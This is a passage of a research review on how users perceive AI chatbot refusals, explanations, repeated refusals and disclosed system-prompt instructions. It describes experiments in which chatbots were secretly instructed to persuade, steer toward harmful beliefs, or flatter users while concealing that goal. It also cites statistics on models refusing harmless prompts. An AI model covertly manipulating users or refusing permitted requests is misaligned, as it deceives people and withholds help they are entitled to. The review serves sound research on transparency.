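The Arena votes favour the first prediction, since policy refusals did worse. But answers with an ethical warning won 27% of the time against ordinary replies, about the same as answers with a technical warning (25%), which doesn't fit a general dislike of moral comment. People seem willing to put up with a remark about gambling if they get the betting formula. They may dislike the combination of judgement and refusal, or just the refusal.

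The best support for the second prediction comes from research on robots. *When Robots Say No* (2025) asked people, most of them in Ukraine, to read short scenarios in which a human gives a robot an unsafe command and rate the robot on seven-point scales. Robots that obeyed averaged 2.84 for trust, while those that refused empathically or constructively averaged 6.11 and 6.20, respectively.

These participants were onlookers who wanted nothing from the robot and could see that the command was unsafe, whereas Arena voters had written the prompts themselves, and most of the refused prompts weren't flagged. People could well approve when a machine refuses someone else's dangerous order but be annoyed when it refuses their own joke, so both predictions may be right, for different people and different requests. The ratings also measure trust, and an Arena voter could trust a cautious model more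 but still vote for the one that answered.

### An experiment that varies only the reason

To find out whether the reason matters, researchers would need to give people the same request and randomly vary the reason for declining it. No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have done this with reasons such as the law, possible harm, company policy and an instruction from the business running the system. Zheng and colleagues varied the form of the refusal, and the refusals that gave a reason typically cited harm. Wester and colleagues covered technical limits and policies, but in separate studies. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* covers systems that say they can't answer, but doesn't compare them with systems that cite a rule.

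The shopping assistant would suit such an experiment well, because the request for a wine is harmless and each reason is plausible. One group of customers could read that the law restricts advice on alcohol, another that alcohol is bad for people's health, a third that the developer's policy forbids such advice, and a fourth that the supermarket has told the assistant not to recommend alcohol. The replies would have to be equally long, polite and helpful.

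The two predictions differ most on the health reason. It is a comment on the customer's choice, so it should do worst if people resent being judged and best if they value signs of care. A fifth group could read that the wine list hasn't been loaded, which would allow a comparison of policy with inability for the same request. Results for the company and supermarket versions would be harder to interpret, since customers also learn from them whom to blame.

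## Do reasons still help when refusals recur, and do they raise trust?

A reason makes an occasional refusal more satisfying, but it seems to help much less when people get several refusals in one session. There is little evidence that reasons increase trust in the system. The main evidence on both points is an experiment by Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, in which a chatbot said it lacked good enough information to reply, so it offers only indirect evidence about refusals based on rules.

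### Two refusals or four

The researchers recruited 600 people in the United States through Prolific and analysed the ratings of 599, excluding one who failed an attention check. Each participant saw 18 questions on subjects such as health, law and finance. When a participant clicked an arrow, an answer appeared as if the chatbot were typing it, though GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had written all the answers beforehand. Half of the answers were true, and the rest were hallucinations, plausible but false statements that the models had been instructed to produce. For example, when asked whether US lawyers can lie for a client, the chatbot might answer that they can sometimes bend the truth. Participants learned only at the end that some answers were false.

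One group of participants received 18 answers and no refusals. The other four groups received either two or four refusals, with or without a reason. Refusals without a reason said "I'm unable to answer that question." Those with a reason added that the chatbot couldn't find enough relevant information or had found conflicting information.

Even the "infrequent" condition, with two refusals in 18 (11%), is well above the 1.2–3.9% that Dai and colleagues recorded when they monitored commercial models. The researchers based the higher rate, 22%, on a benchmark in which one model refused 23.4% of harmless prompts.

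Participants rated their satisfaction with each reply from 1 ("not at all satisfied") to 5 ("completely satisfied"). The last column below combines the group averages into one figure for all 18 replies:

| Group | True answers | False answers | Refusals | All 18 replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No refusals | 3.78 | 2.97 | – | 3.38 |
| Two bare refusals | 3.75 | 2.98 | 1.23 | 3.13 |
| Two explained refusals | 3.77 | 2.99 | 1.91 | 3.21 |
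| Four bare refusals | 3.75 | 3.03 | 1.24 | 2.91 |
| Four explained refusals | 3.78 | 3.09 | 1.41 | 2.98 |

With two refusals, giving a reason raised satisfaction from 1.23 to 1.91. With four, the rise from 1.24 to 1.41 was not statistically significant. The two gains also differed significantly from each other. This comparison is the more important test, because one gain can be significant and the other not without the two differing significantly.

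When refusals were infrequent, giving a reason closed about 27% of the gap between a bare refusal and a true answer, similar to the 22% in Zheng and colleagues' experiment. When refusals were frequent, it closed about 7%.

Bare refusals scored 1.2 at both frequencies, on a scale that starts at 1. The ratings could hardly have gone lower, so the lack of a difference doesn't show that people are indifferent to how often a system refuses.

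### A small gain across the conversation

A gain of 0.68 points on two replies out of 18 adds only about 0.08 to a participant's average satisfaction (0.68 × 2 ÷ 18). Having two bare refusals instead of four made a difference of 0.22 points, nearly three times as much. A developer who wants happier users would therefore do better to remove unnecessary refusals than to explain them.

Nahar and colleagues also found that average satisfaction was 3.21 in the group that received two explained refusals and 3.38 in the group that received none, a barely significant difference (p = .049). So the explanations restored some of the satisfaction lost to the refusals, but probably not all of it.

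These averages aren't a good reason to make a system answer everything. Participants in this experiment liked having two refusals replaced with answers, but only one of those answers was true.

### Did the reasons wear thin?

Nahar and colleagues conclude that an explanation can't make up for a system that repeatedly fails to answer. That may be right, but in their design the reasons were repeated as the number of refusals rose. Participants with two refusals saw each of the two stock reasons once, while those with four saw each reason twice. The second group may have tired of the repeated reasons more than of the refusals.

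Zheng and colleagues' results give some support to this alternative. Reasons still helped in their experiment, even though refusals were far more frequent. Each participant saw only one explained refusal, so no reason could become repetitive. But the two experiments also differ in other ways, including the kind of reason given and whether the request came with a motive.

Fatigue can't explain the whole drop either. If the participants with four explained refusals had rated their first two at 1.91, as the group with two refusals did, an average of 1.41 would have required rating the last two at about 0.9, and the scale doesn't go that low. The survey also didn't allow them to go back and lower their earlier ratings.

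So the people who saw four refusals must have given lower ratings even to some of the early ones. Up to the first refusal, both groups had seen the same mixture of true and false answers. After that, refusals came closer together for the group with four, which could have annoyed people sooner. Chance differences between groups of about 120 people may also have contributed, in which case the true drop is smaller than the measured one. Average ratings for each of the four refusals would help to settle this. The paper doesn't report them, but the researchers have published their data.

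### Why people rated false answers above refusals

In every group that saw refusals, participants were more satisfied with false answers than with refusals, explained or not. They still rated false answers as less accurate than true ones, at roughly 3.1 against 3.9 on a five-point scale.

Nahar and colleagues infer that satisfaction depends partly on getting a definite answer, whether or not it seems accurate. But the accuracy rating of 3.1 is close to the middle of the scale, so the typical participant thought the answer might well be right. An answer that might be right has some chance of being useful, unlike a refusal.

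Participants also had no personal stake in the answers. Someone asking whether two medicines are safe to take together would have more reason to prefer "I found conflicting information" to a guess. At the end of the session, participants rated how far they agreed that they would rather get some answer from an AI system than none. The average was 3.03 out of 5, almost neutral, so in principle they cared less about getting an answer than their ratings of individual replies suggest.

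The preference could still do harm if developers use such ratings to train models. Nahar and colleagues warn that a model rewarded for satisfying people would learn to guess when uncertain.

### Refusing did not make other answers more credible

Nahar and colleagues found no sign that refusing some questions makes a chatbot's other answers more believable. Participants rated the answers of chatbots that sometimes refused no more accurate than those of a chatbot that always answered. Neither the number of refusals nor the reasons given made a difference.

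The researchers also asked people to rate how confident the chatbot seemed about each reply, from 0% to 100%. Refusals scored about 46 points lower than answers, but answers seemed equally confident in every group. People apparently took a refusal to mean that the chatbot was unsure about that question, and drew no conclusion about the other questions. Reasons didn't make refusals seem more confident, so apparent confidence can't explain why people found some refusals more satisfying.

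However, refusing did not make these chatbots' answers more accurate. To make room for refusals, the researchers removed true and false answers in equal numbers, so half of the remaining answers were false in every group. A well-designed system would mostly refuse the questions it was going to get wrong, so a larger share of its answers would be true, and users might come to notice that. The experiment shows that people don't assume a chatbot is careful just because it refuses, but it can't show whether they would recognise caution that improved the answers.

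### Opinions of the system as a whole

After the 18 replies, participants rated the chatbot on 13 items. Three concerned trust: "trustworthy", "believable" and "reliable". The others covered warmth, competence, usefulness and whether the person intended to use the system again. People who rated the chatbot highly on one item tended to do so on the rest, so the researchers averaged all 13 into a single score.

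That score didn't differ significantly between the five groups, so neither refusals nor the reasons given for them had a significant effect on it, whether refusals were frequent or not. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, though, refusals clearly reduced willingness to use the chatbot again, perhaps because participants answered that question straight after each reply. Nahar and colleagues' result fits earlier research they cite, where people judged systems that withheld uncertain predictions to be as competent and trustworthy as systems that always gave one.

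This is weak evidence that reasons leave trust unchanged. The paper doesn't report each group's score on the three trust items alone, so the other ten items could have masked an effect on them. Judging by the spread of the scores, the comparison between people who saw reasons and people who didn't has a margin of error of roughly 0.17 points, so the experiment could also have missed a small effect. Every participant had also just read a list of answers, half of them false, and this may have influenced their opinion more than two or four refusals did.

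General trust ratings can also fail to reflect changes that people describe in their own words. *Safety Nudges* (2026) tested prompts that alert people to risks while they use a chatbot. Participants came to see the chatbot's replies as less consistently correct, but their overall trust fell by only 0.07 points, which wasn't significant. Of the 32 people whose trust rating didn't change, 19 said they had become more cautious or critical. The prompts weren't about refusals, but giving reasons for refusals could likewise change how people think about particular replies without changing the score they give the system.

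Reasons did seem to affect what people thought of AI refusals in general. The researchers asked participants whether they saw refusals as a sign of failure, found them frustrating or felt disengaged by them. Those who had seen explained refusals answered less negatively at both refusal frequencies. The researchers call this measure exploratory, so the result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

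### People who dislike uncertainty

People differ in their *need for cognitive closure*, the desire for definite answers and discomfort with ambiguity. Nahar and colleagues measured it before the task with six statements, such as "I don't like situations that are uncertain." They expected people with a high need for closure to react worst to refusals, because a refusal leaves their question unanswered.

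Need for closure did not make the expected difference to ratings of individual replies. Participants rated answers about 1.9 points more satisfying than refusals, whether their need for closure was low, average or high.

The difference appeared only when people judged the whole system. Among those with a high need for closure (one standard deviation above average), the chatbot that never refused scored 0.41 points higher than the chatbots that refused. The difference was not significant among people with an average or low need. An unanswered question may bother almost everyone when it happens, but people who dislike uncertainty may be more likely to hold it against the system afterwards.

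People with a high need for closure were also worse at telling true answers from false ones. They rated true answers 0.72 points more accurate than false ones, compared with 0.93 points among people with a low need for closure. A developer who reduced refusals to please these users would therefore give more false answers to the people least able to spot them. Nahar and colleagues suggest giving these users fuller explanations or clearer next steps instead.

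It isn't clear that explanations would help people with a high need for closure more than other people. Averaged over every kind of reply, satisfaction was 0.28 points higher with explanations among people with a high need for closure and 0.05 points higher among people with a low need. But that average includes the true and false answers, which came with no explanation. For refusals alone, the difference was not statistically significant (p = .068).

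### Would a reason based on a rule wear out too?

These results are hard to apply to restrictions, mainly because the chatbot never cited a rule as its reason for refusing. It always blamed missing or conflicting information, which was untrue because the researchers had a correct answer to every question. The questions were also harmless, and Nahar and colleagues left out polarising topics such as politics and religion, where policy refusals are more likely.

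Repetition could have a different effect when the chatbot cites a rule rather than a lack of information. A chatbot that keeps saying it lacks information about one subject after another begins to look incompetent. But if the supermarket's assistant explains that it can't recommend alcohol, a customer who then asks about beer can expect another refusal. The second explanation adds little, but the refusal is consistent with the first. However, a customer who finds the rule silly might become more irritated each time, and the Chatbot Arena votes suggest that people like policy refusals less to begin with. We can't tell from the experiment which would happen.

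It also allowed no conversation. Participants read a question someone else had chosen and saw the reply, but they couldn't rephrase the question or supply the missing information. Their ratings therefore don't measure how much a reason helps people decide what to try next.

### When people test a chatbot on purpose

Some people ask a chatbot for something just to see whether it will refuse. In *How Probing for Problems and Bias Affects Perceptions of AI Chatbot Trustworthiness*, Tolsdorf, Luo and colleagues (2026) asked 254 people in the United States to look for problematic, questionable or unfair replies from a chatbot. In 551 open-ended conversations, participants mostly tried topics related to their everyday use and often failed to find the problems they expected. Their ratings of the chatbot's trustworthiness rose afterwards, whether or not they had found problems.

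The University of Maryland's *Rethinking the “Charisma Trap” in Human-AI Interaction*, a news story about the study, describes participants looking for "obvious" problems such as political favouritism or instructions for illegal acts. In its example, a user checks whether a chatbot will provide a bomb recipe and counts a refusal as a pass, but overlooks subtler social biases. Similarly, onlookers in the robot study gave high trust ratings to robots that refused unsafe commands.

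So refusals may have contributed to the rise in trust, but neither the abstract nor the news story gives a separate result for them. Because trust rose even among people who found problems, the cause may have been something else about the conversations. Tolsdorf and colleagues point to how well the chatbot performed and how useful it seemed. They also think people tend to treat its output as deliberate and reasoned. If they are right, a fluent explanation for a refusal could win trust even when it is false, as the reasons in Nahar and colleagues' experiment were.

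### When more explanation lowers trust

An older experiment suggests that the kind of explanation matters more than the amount. *How Much Information?* (Kizilcec, 2016) studied 103 learners on an online course who graded one another's essays. An algorithm then adjusted the grades to correct for harsh, lenient or inaccurate graders.

The idea came from a university class in which some students had a harsher grader than others. They felt better when the instructor promised a statistical correction, but were upset again when they saw their original and adjusted grades side by side.

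Kizilcec randomly assigned each learner to one of three versions of the results page. The first gave only the grade. The second added a short explanation of how and why the algorithm had adjusted it. The third gave the same explanation and also showed the individual grades from other learners and the adjustments to them. Learners then answered four questions about trust, which Kizilcec averaged on a scale from 0 to 6:

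| Information shown | Grade lower than expected | Grade about as expected |
|---|---|---|
| Grade only | 3.02 | 4.18 |
| Grade and explanation | 3.72 | 3.70 |
| Grade, explanation and individual grades | 2.77 | 3.89 |

Among learners who had expected a better grade, trust was higher with the explanation than without it, but lowest when they also saw the individual grades. Kizilcec suggests that the extra figures may have confused people, or may have drawn their attention away from the fairness of the procedure and back to the disappointing result. The first reason has some support, because learners said they understood the grading better with the explanation alone.

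That difference in understanding also complicates the result, because one of the four "trust" questions was how well learners understood the way their grade was calculated. A confusing page would therefore lower the trust score even if learners trusted the system just as much. Each cell of the table also had only about 17 learners on average. Kizilcec found that the effect of the extra information depended on whether learners were disappointed, but didn't directly compare the three averages for the disappointed group.

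Later research hasn't shown that explaining an algorithm reliably raises trust. In at least one experiment, on university admissions decisions, explanations improved people's understanding of an algorithm without changing their trust in it. Similarly, Nahar and colleagues found that the chatbot's overall score was no higher when it explained its refusals than when it didn't.

A refusal is also a disappointing result, so Kizilcec's findings may apply to the wine question, though a grade is a judgement of someone's work and a refusal usually isn't. The explanation that did best described an effort to treat learners fairly. A shopping assistant could similarly say that it can't check customers' ages and so gives everyone the same answer. The equivalent of showing individual grades might be showing the score a filter gave the customer's question. That would be more transparent, but it would tell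 an adult planning dinner that the system had rated their question as a risk.

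## How do people react when they learn that hidden instructions shape the answers?

Most people say they would like to know what a chatbot's hidden instructions contain. But when experiments revealed a chatbot's hidden aim to participants, they thought worse of the chatbot, and it changed their minds less. Those chatbots were set up to secretly steer people, so the results are only indirect evidence of how people react when an assistant discloses an ordinary restriction.

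### What users say they want to see

Many developers keep their system prompts confidential, so Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026), in *Who Controls the Conversation?*, collected 1,309 prompts from public sources. Only 32 came from official channels such as Anthropic's release notes. Another 1,107 were instructions for custom versions of ChatGPT that people set up for a single purpose, such as teaching German to beginners. The rest came from public collections that include leaked prompts. The sample is therefore a better guide to the prompts behind small custom chatbots than to those behind large businesses' assistants.

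The researchers sorted the contents into seven topics: the AI's role, its capabilities, its communication style, safety and legal compliance, its tools and operating environment, its values, and the quality of its answers. Restrictions fell under more than one topic. For example, an instruction not to give medical, financial or legal advice counted as safety, while one to refuse violent or hateful requests counted as values.

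Neumann and colleagues then surveyed 109 people from 19 countries, more than half of them in the United Kingdom or the United States. All had used a chatbot, and 43% already knew that system prompts existed. Each participant read real examples from three of the seven topics and rated how comfortable they were with AI systems that follow such prompts, from 1 ("very comfortable") to 5 ("very uncomfortable").

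People were most comfortable with prompts about safety and compliance (average rating 1.76) and least comfortable with prompts that gave the AI a role or identity (2.39). Both averages are on the comfortable side of the midpoint. The safety examples included an instruction never to reveal details of the AI's programming, so the rating doesn't separate comfort with safety rules from comfort with keeping them secret.

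When participants divided 100 points among ten possible risks of system prompts, they gave the most to the risk that prompts build in biased viewpoints. Several suspected that a company might use its prompt to push its own agenda.

Most participants (68%) wanted to see what system prompts contain, and another 21% said it depended on the situation. One such situation was a refusal. A participant whose innocent requests had sometimes failed wrote, "I get curious about the system prompt limiting the AI." Participants most often wanted disclosure when they first use a system (60%), when the system changes (55%) and whenever they open the settings (55%). About a third chose a message that highlights the lines responsible for an unwanted answer, the option closest to explaining a refusal as it happens.

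Most participants (79%) also wanted some influence over the instructions, but only 8% wanted to edit them without limits. More wanted to set preferences or pick from ready-made options, and some worried that full control would be unsafe or too difficult for them. Nearly three-quarters accepted that publishing system prompts could help attackers get past safeguards, yet most still wanted disclosure.

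Trust was among the most common reasons for wanting to see a chatbot's instructions, along with learning what the AI can and can't do. But Neumann and colleagues didn't measure anyone's trust in a chatbot before and after showing them its prompt. People may ask to see instructions because they already have doubts, and reading them could confirm those doubts. A shopper who learns that an assistant is instructed to recommend the store's own brand first may be glad to know but trust the assistant less.

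### Revealing an attempt to persuade

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested what happens when people do read the instructions. They had 1,500 adults in the United Kingdom discuss a policy with a chatbot that supposedly represented a campaign. The chatbot's system prompt told it to win their support with facts and evidence, and not to reveal this goal. Participants rated the policy from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

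The researchers randomly assigned about 500 people to each of three versions of the survey page. The first had no label. The second told participants, on a card before the chat and a banner during it, that they were talking to an AI. The third added that the chatbot had instructions to change their opinion and to hide this from them, named the position it would argue for, and quoted the instructions. Every group used the same chatbot, which had no information about which version a participant had seen.

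| What participants saw | Average rise in support for the policy |
|---|---|
| No label | 12.6 points |
| AI label | 13.1 points |
| AI label and persuasive intent | 6.3 points |

Disclosing the intent roughly halved the persuasion, while the AI label made no meaningful difference. Almost everyone in all three groups (98–99%) knew afterwards that they had talked to an AI, so the label can't have told them much. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required providers to make sure people know when they are dealing with a chatbot, but that knowledge doesn't seem to be enough to help them resist covert influence.

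People who saw the intent disclosure reported arguing back more than those who saw only the AI label, and they found the chatbot more manipulative and slightly colder. They weren't significantly angrier. They also found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it, so the disclosure damaged the organisation's reputation as well as the chatbot's.

The halving may not apply to every topic, because Rauchfleisch and Jungherr chose 60 policies on which a chatbot had been fairly persuasive in earlier research. But the estimated effect of the disclosure was in the same direction for all 60. The disclosure also revealed the chatbot's goal, its method and its order to conceal the goal all at once, so the effect of each is unclear. Participants might have minded the persuasion attempt much less if the chatbot had been free to admit to it.

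Participants whose opinions changed less didn't necessarily judge the arguments better. The chatbot had instructions to argue from evidence, and it is a mistake to ignore a sound argument because of the speaker's motive. The attitude ratings can't show whether participants discounted only the weak arguments or all of them.

### Pointing out manipulation as it happens

Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, put the disclosure in the conversation itself. They had 488 people in the United States ask a chatbot for advice on a topic such as work habits or whether to trust companies with personal data. The chatbot had secret instructions to steer each person towards a harmful belief.

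For 238 participants, an interface called DISARM interrupted the conversation after the chatbot's third reply to warn that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, DISARM tagged replies that used a manipulative tactic, such as flattery or a false appeal to authority. Participants could open a tagged reply to see the relevant phrase, how the tactic might affect them and the hidden incentive it might serve. The other 250 participants talked to the same chatbot without DISARM.

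People's beliefs moved 15.3 points towards the chatbot's aim on a scale from 0 to 100 without the disclosures and 3.3 points with them, a reduction of 78%.

Smith and colleagues report changes in opinion as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual ratings spread around the average. For example, the average rating of how ethical the chatbot was was 4.59 out of 7 without disclosures and 2.81 with them. Dividing the 1.78-point difference by the standard deviation of about 2.1 gives a *d* of −0.85. The minus sign means that the group with disclosures gave the lower rating.

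By a common rule of thumb, a *d* of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a *d* of −0.85 would mean that the average person who saw the disclosures gave a lower rating than about 80% of those who didn't, and −0.52 would mean a lower rating than about 70%.

| Rating from 1 to 7 | Without disclosures | With disclosures | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot is ethical | 4.59 | 2.81 | −0.85 |
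| It had good intentions | 5.02 | 3.51 | −0.84 |
| It is reliable | 4.78 | 3.23 | −0.78 |
| It is capable | 5.09 | 4.09 | −0.52 |
| I plan to act on some of the advice | 4.24 | 3.23 | −0.52 |
| The advice was biased | 4.30 | 5.55 | +0.67 |

The disclosures hurt people's opinion of the chatbot's character more than their opinion of its competence. They also changed people's opinions of the chatbot more than their plans to follow its advice. Smith and colleagues call these plans "intended reliance", but nobody checked what people did afterwards.

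At the end, the researchers told everyone what the chatbot had been trying to do. Among people who had seen no disclosures, the average intention to act on the advice then fell to 3.63, still higher than the 3.23 reported before this explanation by the group that had seen disclosures. Finding out later may protect people less than finding out during the conversation, though DISARM also gave more detail than the final explanation.

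The tags were unusually accurate, because the chatbot had to record which tactic it would use before it wrote each reply, and DISARM read that record. A real interface would have to detect manipulation from the conversation alone. When the researchers tried this on 100 replies, two human judges agreed with each other only moderately, and an AI classifier hardly agreed with them. Disclosing a restriction is easier in this respect, because the supermarket knows what it wrote in the system prompt and can tell customers.

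### Warnings about a chatbot that flatters

Vaguer warnings seem to achieve much less. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) examines sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to flatter users and agree with them even when they are wrong. In the experiment, 2,610 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot that had hidden instructions to treat the user's behaviour as reasonable and justified.

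One group saw no label, and another saw a banner saying that the chatbot was an AI. A third group's banner warned that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong", and a fourth group's banner added that this can harm relationships and well-being. As in the persuasion experiment, the plain AI label had no detectable effect.

The two sycophancy warnings slightly lowered people's trust in the chatbot's morals (*d* = −0.18 and −0.16) and their impression of its objectivity (−0.11 for both). Neither warning had a significant effect on how right people believed they had been (−0.08 and −0.09), or on their willingness to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship (+0.06 and −0.01).

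The contrast in the paper's title is weaker than it sounds. The effects on opinions of the chatbot were also small, and −0.11 hardly differs from −0.09, although only −0.11 is statistically significant. Ibrahim and colleagues decided in advance that 0.15 was the smallest effect they cared about. For belief in being right, the 95% confidence intervals for the two sycophancy warnings extend to −0.19 and −0.20, so either warning could still have reduced that belief by 0.15. The results do rule out a protective effect anywhere near as large as DISARM's.

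The content of the warnings may explain the difference. The persuasion card quoted the instructions for the conversation that participants were about to have, and DISARM pointed to particular phrases. The sycophancy banner said only that the chatbot may agree with people who are wrong, not that this chatbot had been instructed to take their side. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people may not think such a general warning applies to them.

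They also suggest that flattery works through feelings that a warning doesn't change, since participants felt just as understood and validated by the chatbot whether or not they had seen one. The subject may also matter, because people probably find it easier to revise a view on tax policy than to accept that they treated a friend badly. The experiments differ in too many ways to tell which explanation is right.

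### Lower trust and better-judged trust

A disclosure that makes people suspicious of every chatbot protects them from manipulative ones, but it also makes them ignore good advice from the rest. To find out whether a disclosure improves people's judgement, researchers would need to test it with both a trustworthy chatbot and an untrustworthy one, and check whether people get better at telling them apart.

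All three experiments used only chatbots that gave people a reason for suspicion, so lower trust looks like a success whether people became more discerning or just more negative. Smith and colleagues recognise the danger of indiscriminate distrust, but no comparison group used DISARM with an honest chatbot.

Some distrust may have spread to other AI assistants. After the final explanation, participants in both groups rated AI assistants in general as less useful and less honest than they had at the start. The belief that AI assistants have users' best interests in mind fell from 4.61 to 4.18 among those who had seen the disclosures, but only from 4.60 to 4.54 among the others. This could be a sensible lesson or an overreaction to one bad example, depending on how common such manipulation is.

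The right response to a hidden instruction depends on what it makes the system do. If customers learn that a supermarket's AI assistant has been told not to recommend alcohol, they should infer nothing from the lack of a wine suggestion about which wine would suit the meal, but they have no new reason to doubt its advice on roasting a chicken. If they learn that it has been told to promote the store's own brand, they should be more sceptical of every product it recommends. A general trust rating might fall in both cases, but the fall would be justified only in the second.

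### Would people react this way to a safety rule?

A safety rule may protect the person asking, as when an assistant won't suggest a dangerous dose of a medicine, or someone else, as when it won't explain how to get into a neighbour's email account. In the second case the rule works against what the user wants, but it gives them no reason to suspect that the assistant's other answers are slanted.

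Businesses can also describe a restriction as a safety measure when it mainly serves them. A rule against discussing competitors' prices keeps useful information from customers, who would be right to trust the assistant less on whether something is good value. So to judge a restriction, people need to know what it covers and have some idea of why it is there.

The survey suggests that people might make this distinction, because participants were most comfortable with safety prompts and worried about prompts that serve a company's agenda. But they were reading examples in a questionnaire. Like the onlookers in the robot study, they hadn't just had their own request refused.

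Secrecy could make users distrustful even when the rule is harmless. Some developers tell their models to keep the system prompt confidential, partly to stop people from finding ways around the safeguards. A customer who discovers the alcohol rule together with an order to hide it may reasonably wonder what else the assistant is hiding. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr revealed the order to conceal and the persuasive goal on the same card, so their experiment can't show how much of the reaction was to the secrecy.

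For these reasons, the falls in trust that Smith and colleagues measured are a poor guide to what would happen if the supermarket disclosed its alcohol rule. Another difference is that in all three experiments the surrounding page exposed or warned about the chatbot, while the chatbot itself disclosed nothing. Customers might give an assistant some credit for volunteering its own rule.

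## What happens when a system says the rule is not its own, or that it disagrees?

No experiment seems to have tested this. Neither Zheng and colleagues nor Nahar and colleagues varied who had made the rule, and the "opinionated" denials in Wester and colleagues' studies may not have been about a rule. No one appears to have compared "I'm not allowed to" with "I won't", or tested an assistant that criticises its own developer.

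All the evidence below on systems that attribute their restrictions to someone else, or dispute them, is therefore indirect. It comes from research on how people make excuses to each other, on machines that blame someone for a mistake, and on robots and chatbots that disobey.

### Four predictions

If the shopping assistant says that the supermarket has told it not to recommend alcohol, the customer may be less annoyed with the assistant and more annoyed with the supermarket. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) summarises a psychological theory that suggests this, the Path Model of Blame. According to the model, people consider who caused an outcome and whether it was intentional. If it wasn't, they consider whether whoever caused it had a duty to prevent it and was able to. An assistant that can't change its instructions has little ability to prevent the outcome.

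Studies of harm done by AI suggest that blame doesn't simply shift from one party to another. In one study described in the same paper, people read about moral violations based on publicised AI failures and attributed more wrongness to the AI, but not to the organisation, programmers or users behind it. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), people blamed an AI slightly less when they also had a developer to judge, but they blamed the human involved less by a similar amount. Naming the supermarket might likewise reduce blame on the assistant only slightly.

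Disputing a restriction might also make an assistant more believable. In 1966 Elaine Walster and colleagues showed that speakers gain credibility when they argue against their own interests. A convicted criminal, for example, was more persuasive when he argued for giving the authorities more power than when he argued for giving them less. An assistant that calls its operator's rule too strict similarly seems to speak against the business that deploys it.

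But an assistant that disagrees with its rule is also telling an annoyed customer that the customer is right. In 1978 Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken found that listeners discount a speaker who seems to be telling them what they want to hear. Someone who knows that chatbots tend to flatter people could easily take "I think that's too strict" as more flattery. The credibility prediction therefore depends on whom the customer thinks the assistant is trying to please.

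Disowning the rule could also weaken its authority. The assistant is usually the only one in the conversation who can defend the rule to a customer, and it can't do that while calling the rule too strict. Some people already distrust such rules. Banks (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior*, interviewed 28 people who weren't AI experts, and one of them said of the topics that chatbots can't discuss that "it can be a form of censorship". An assistant that agreed would confirm that suspicion. This prediction rests on reasoning about authority, not on any test with machines, and whether weakening the rule leads to more attempts to circumvent it is a separate question.

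Finally, an assistant that follows a rule it disputes may look inconsistent. Trust researchers often distinguish beliefs about a system's ability, its benevolence and its *integrity*, which roughly means that it sticks to principles the user finds acceptable. If the assistant says the rule is wrong but enforces it anyway, a customer may wonder what its principles are. But people are used to cashiers who refuse a coupon that expired yesterday and say they think the policy is silly, and few customers would call them hypocrites. Customers might be as understanding of an assistant if they think of it as an employee, but perhaps not if they think of it as a product that the supermarket could have set up differently.

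The last prediction and the one about credibility could both be true. A customer could believe the assistant's criticism of the rule and still trust the assistant less in other ways. A single trust rating might therefore show no change even if one part of trust rose and another fell.

### What excuses do between people

Researchers who study explanations distinguish excuses from justifications. A person who gives an *excuse* admits that something bad happened but denies being fully responsible for it ("I was late because the trains were cancelled"). A person who gives a *justification* accepts responsibility but denies that the act was wrong ("I was late because I stopped to help someone").

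In *To justify or excuse?*, Shaw, Wild and Colquitt (2003) combined 54 independent samples in a meta-analysis. Explanations strongly affected how fair people thought a decision was and whether they cooperated, retaliated or withdrew. They helped more when the outcome was unfavourable, as a refusal is. Excuses helped more than justifications.

An assistant that explains a refusal is justifying the rule, as in "Some people who use this service are under the legal drinking age." An assistant that attributes the restriction to someone else is offering something closer to an excuse, because it denies responsibility, although it doesn't concede that anything is wrong. An assistant that disputes the restriction does both, so its excuse is the most complete of the three. If the meta-analysis applied directly to AI systems, customers would rather hear that the supermarket gave an instruction than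 hear the reason for it, and they might like the disputed version best.

Shaw and colleagues explain their results with fairness theory, in which people assign blame by comparing what happened with what might have happened, asking whether the other party *could* and *should* have acted differently. An excuse addresses the first question and a justification addresses the second. When the assistant says that the supermarket's rule is too strict, it implies that the supermarket could and should have acted differently but that the assistant itself couldn't have. On this theory, disputing the restriction would protect the assistant's reputation and harm the supermarket's.

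This is a problem for any business that expects a polite excuse to calm its customers. When a manager blames head office for a pay cut, the employee may think better of the manager but worse of head office. The supermarket is like head office here, but it also owns the assistant. Customers who don't distinguish between the two would hear the company blaming itself as if it were someone else.

Excuses also have to be good to work. According to PLANSPONSOR, a trade news outlet, the meta-analysis showed that managers were generally better off denying responsibility or citing believable mitigating circumstances. *Explanations*, a study of how firms recover from service failures, similarly found that apologies and excuses satisfied customers more than justifications did, but only when customers judged the explanation to be of high quality.

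In the wine example, the system's statement that the rule is not its own is true, so users could easily believe it. But it may still be a poor explanation, and a customer who wanted a reason might rate it well below the one about under-age users.

### A system that blames its developers

The closest test of a system attributing a restriction to someone else involved mistakes instead of refusals. In *Role of Effective Communication in Trust Building* (Khan and Buck, 2019), 147 people worked with an automated system to classify images. After each of five rounds, a message acknowledged the system's errors. Depending on the participant, the system blamed itself ("I was not able..."), its developers ("The developers were not able..."), or a third-party algorithm it had used. The researchers also varied how reliable the system was.

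Participants chose how many images to give the system, and their pay depended on how well they and the system did together. The number of images they gave it measured reliance, and a survey after the game measured stated trust.

Participants said they trusted the system more when it blamed itself than when it blamed its developers. The number of images they gave it depended on its reliability, with no detectable effect of whom it blamed. With about 49 people per message, the experiment could have missed a modest effect on reliance. But participants had money at stake and could see how often the system was right, so they had little reason to rely on the wording of a message. A customer who asks a system one question about wine has no record of its accuracy to consult.

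Khan and Buck conclude that people treat an automated system as a social actor separate from its developers and don't equate its errors with theirs. If participants had seen the two as one, it shouldn't have mattered which of them took the blame.

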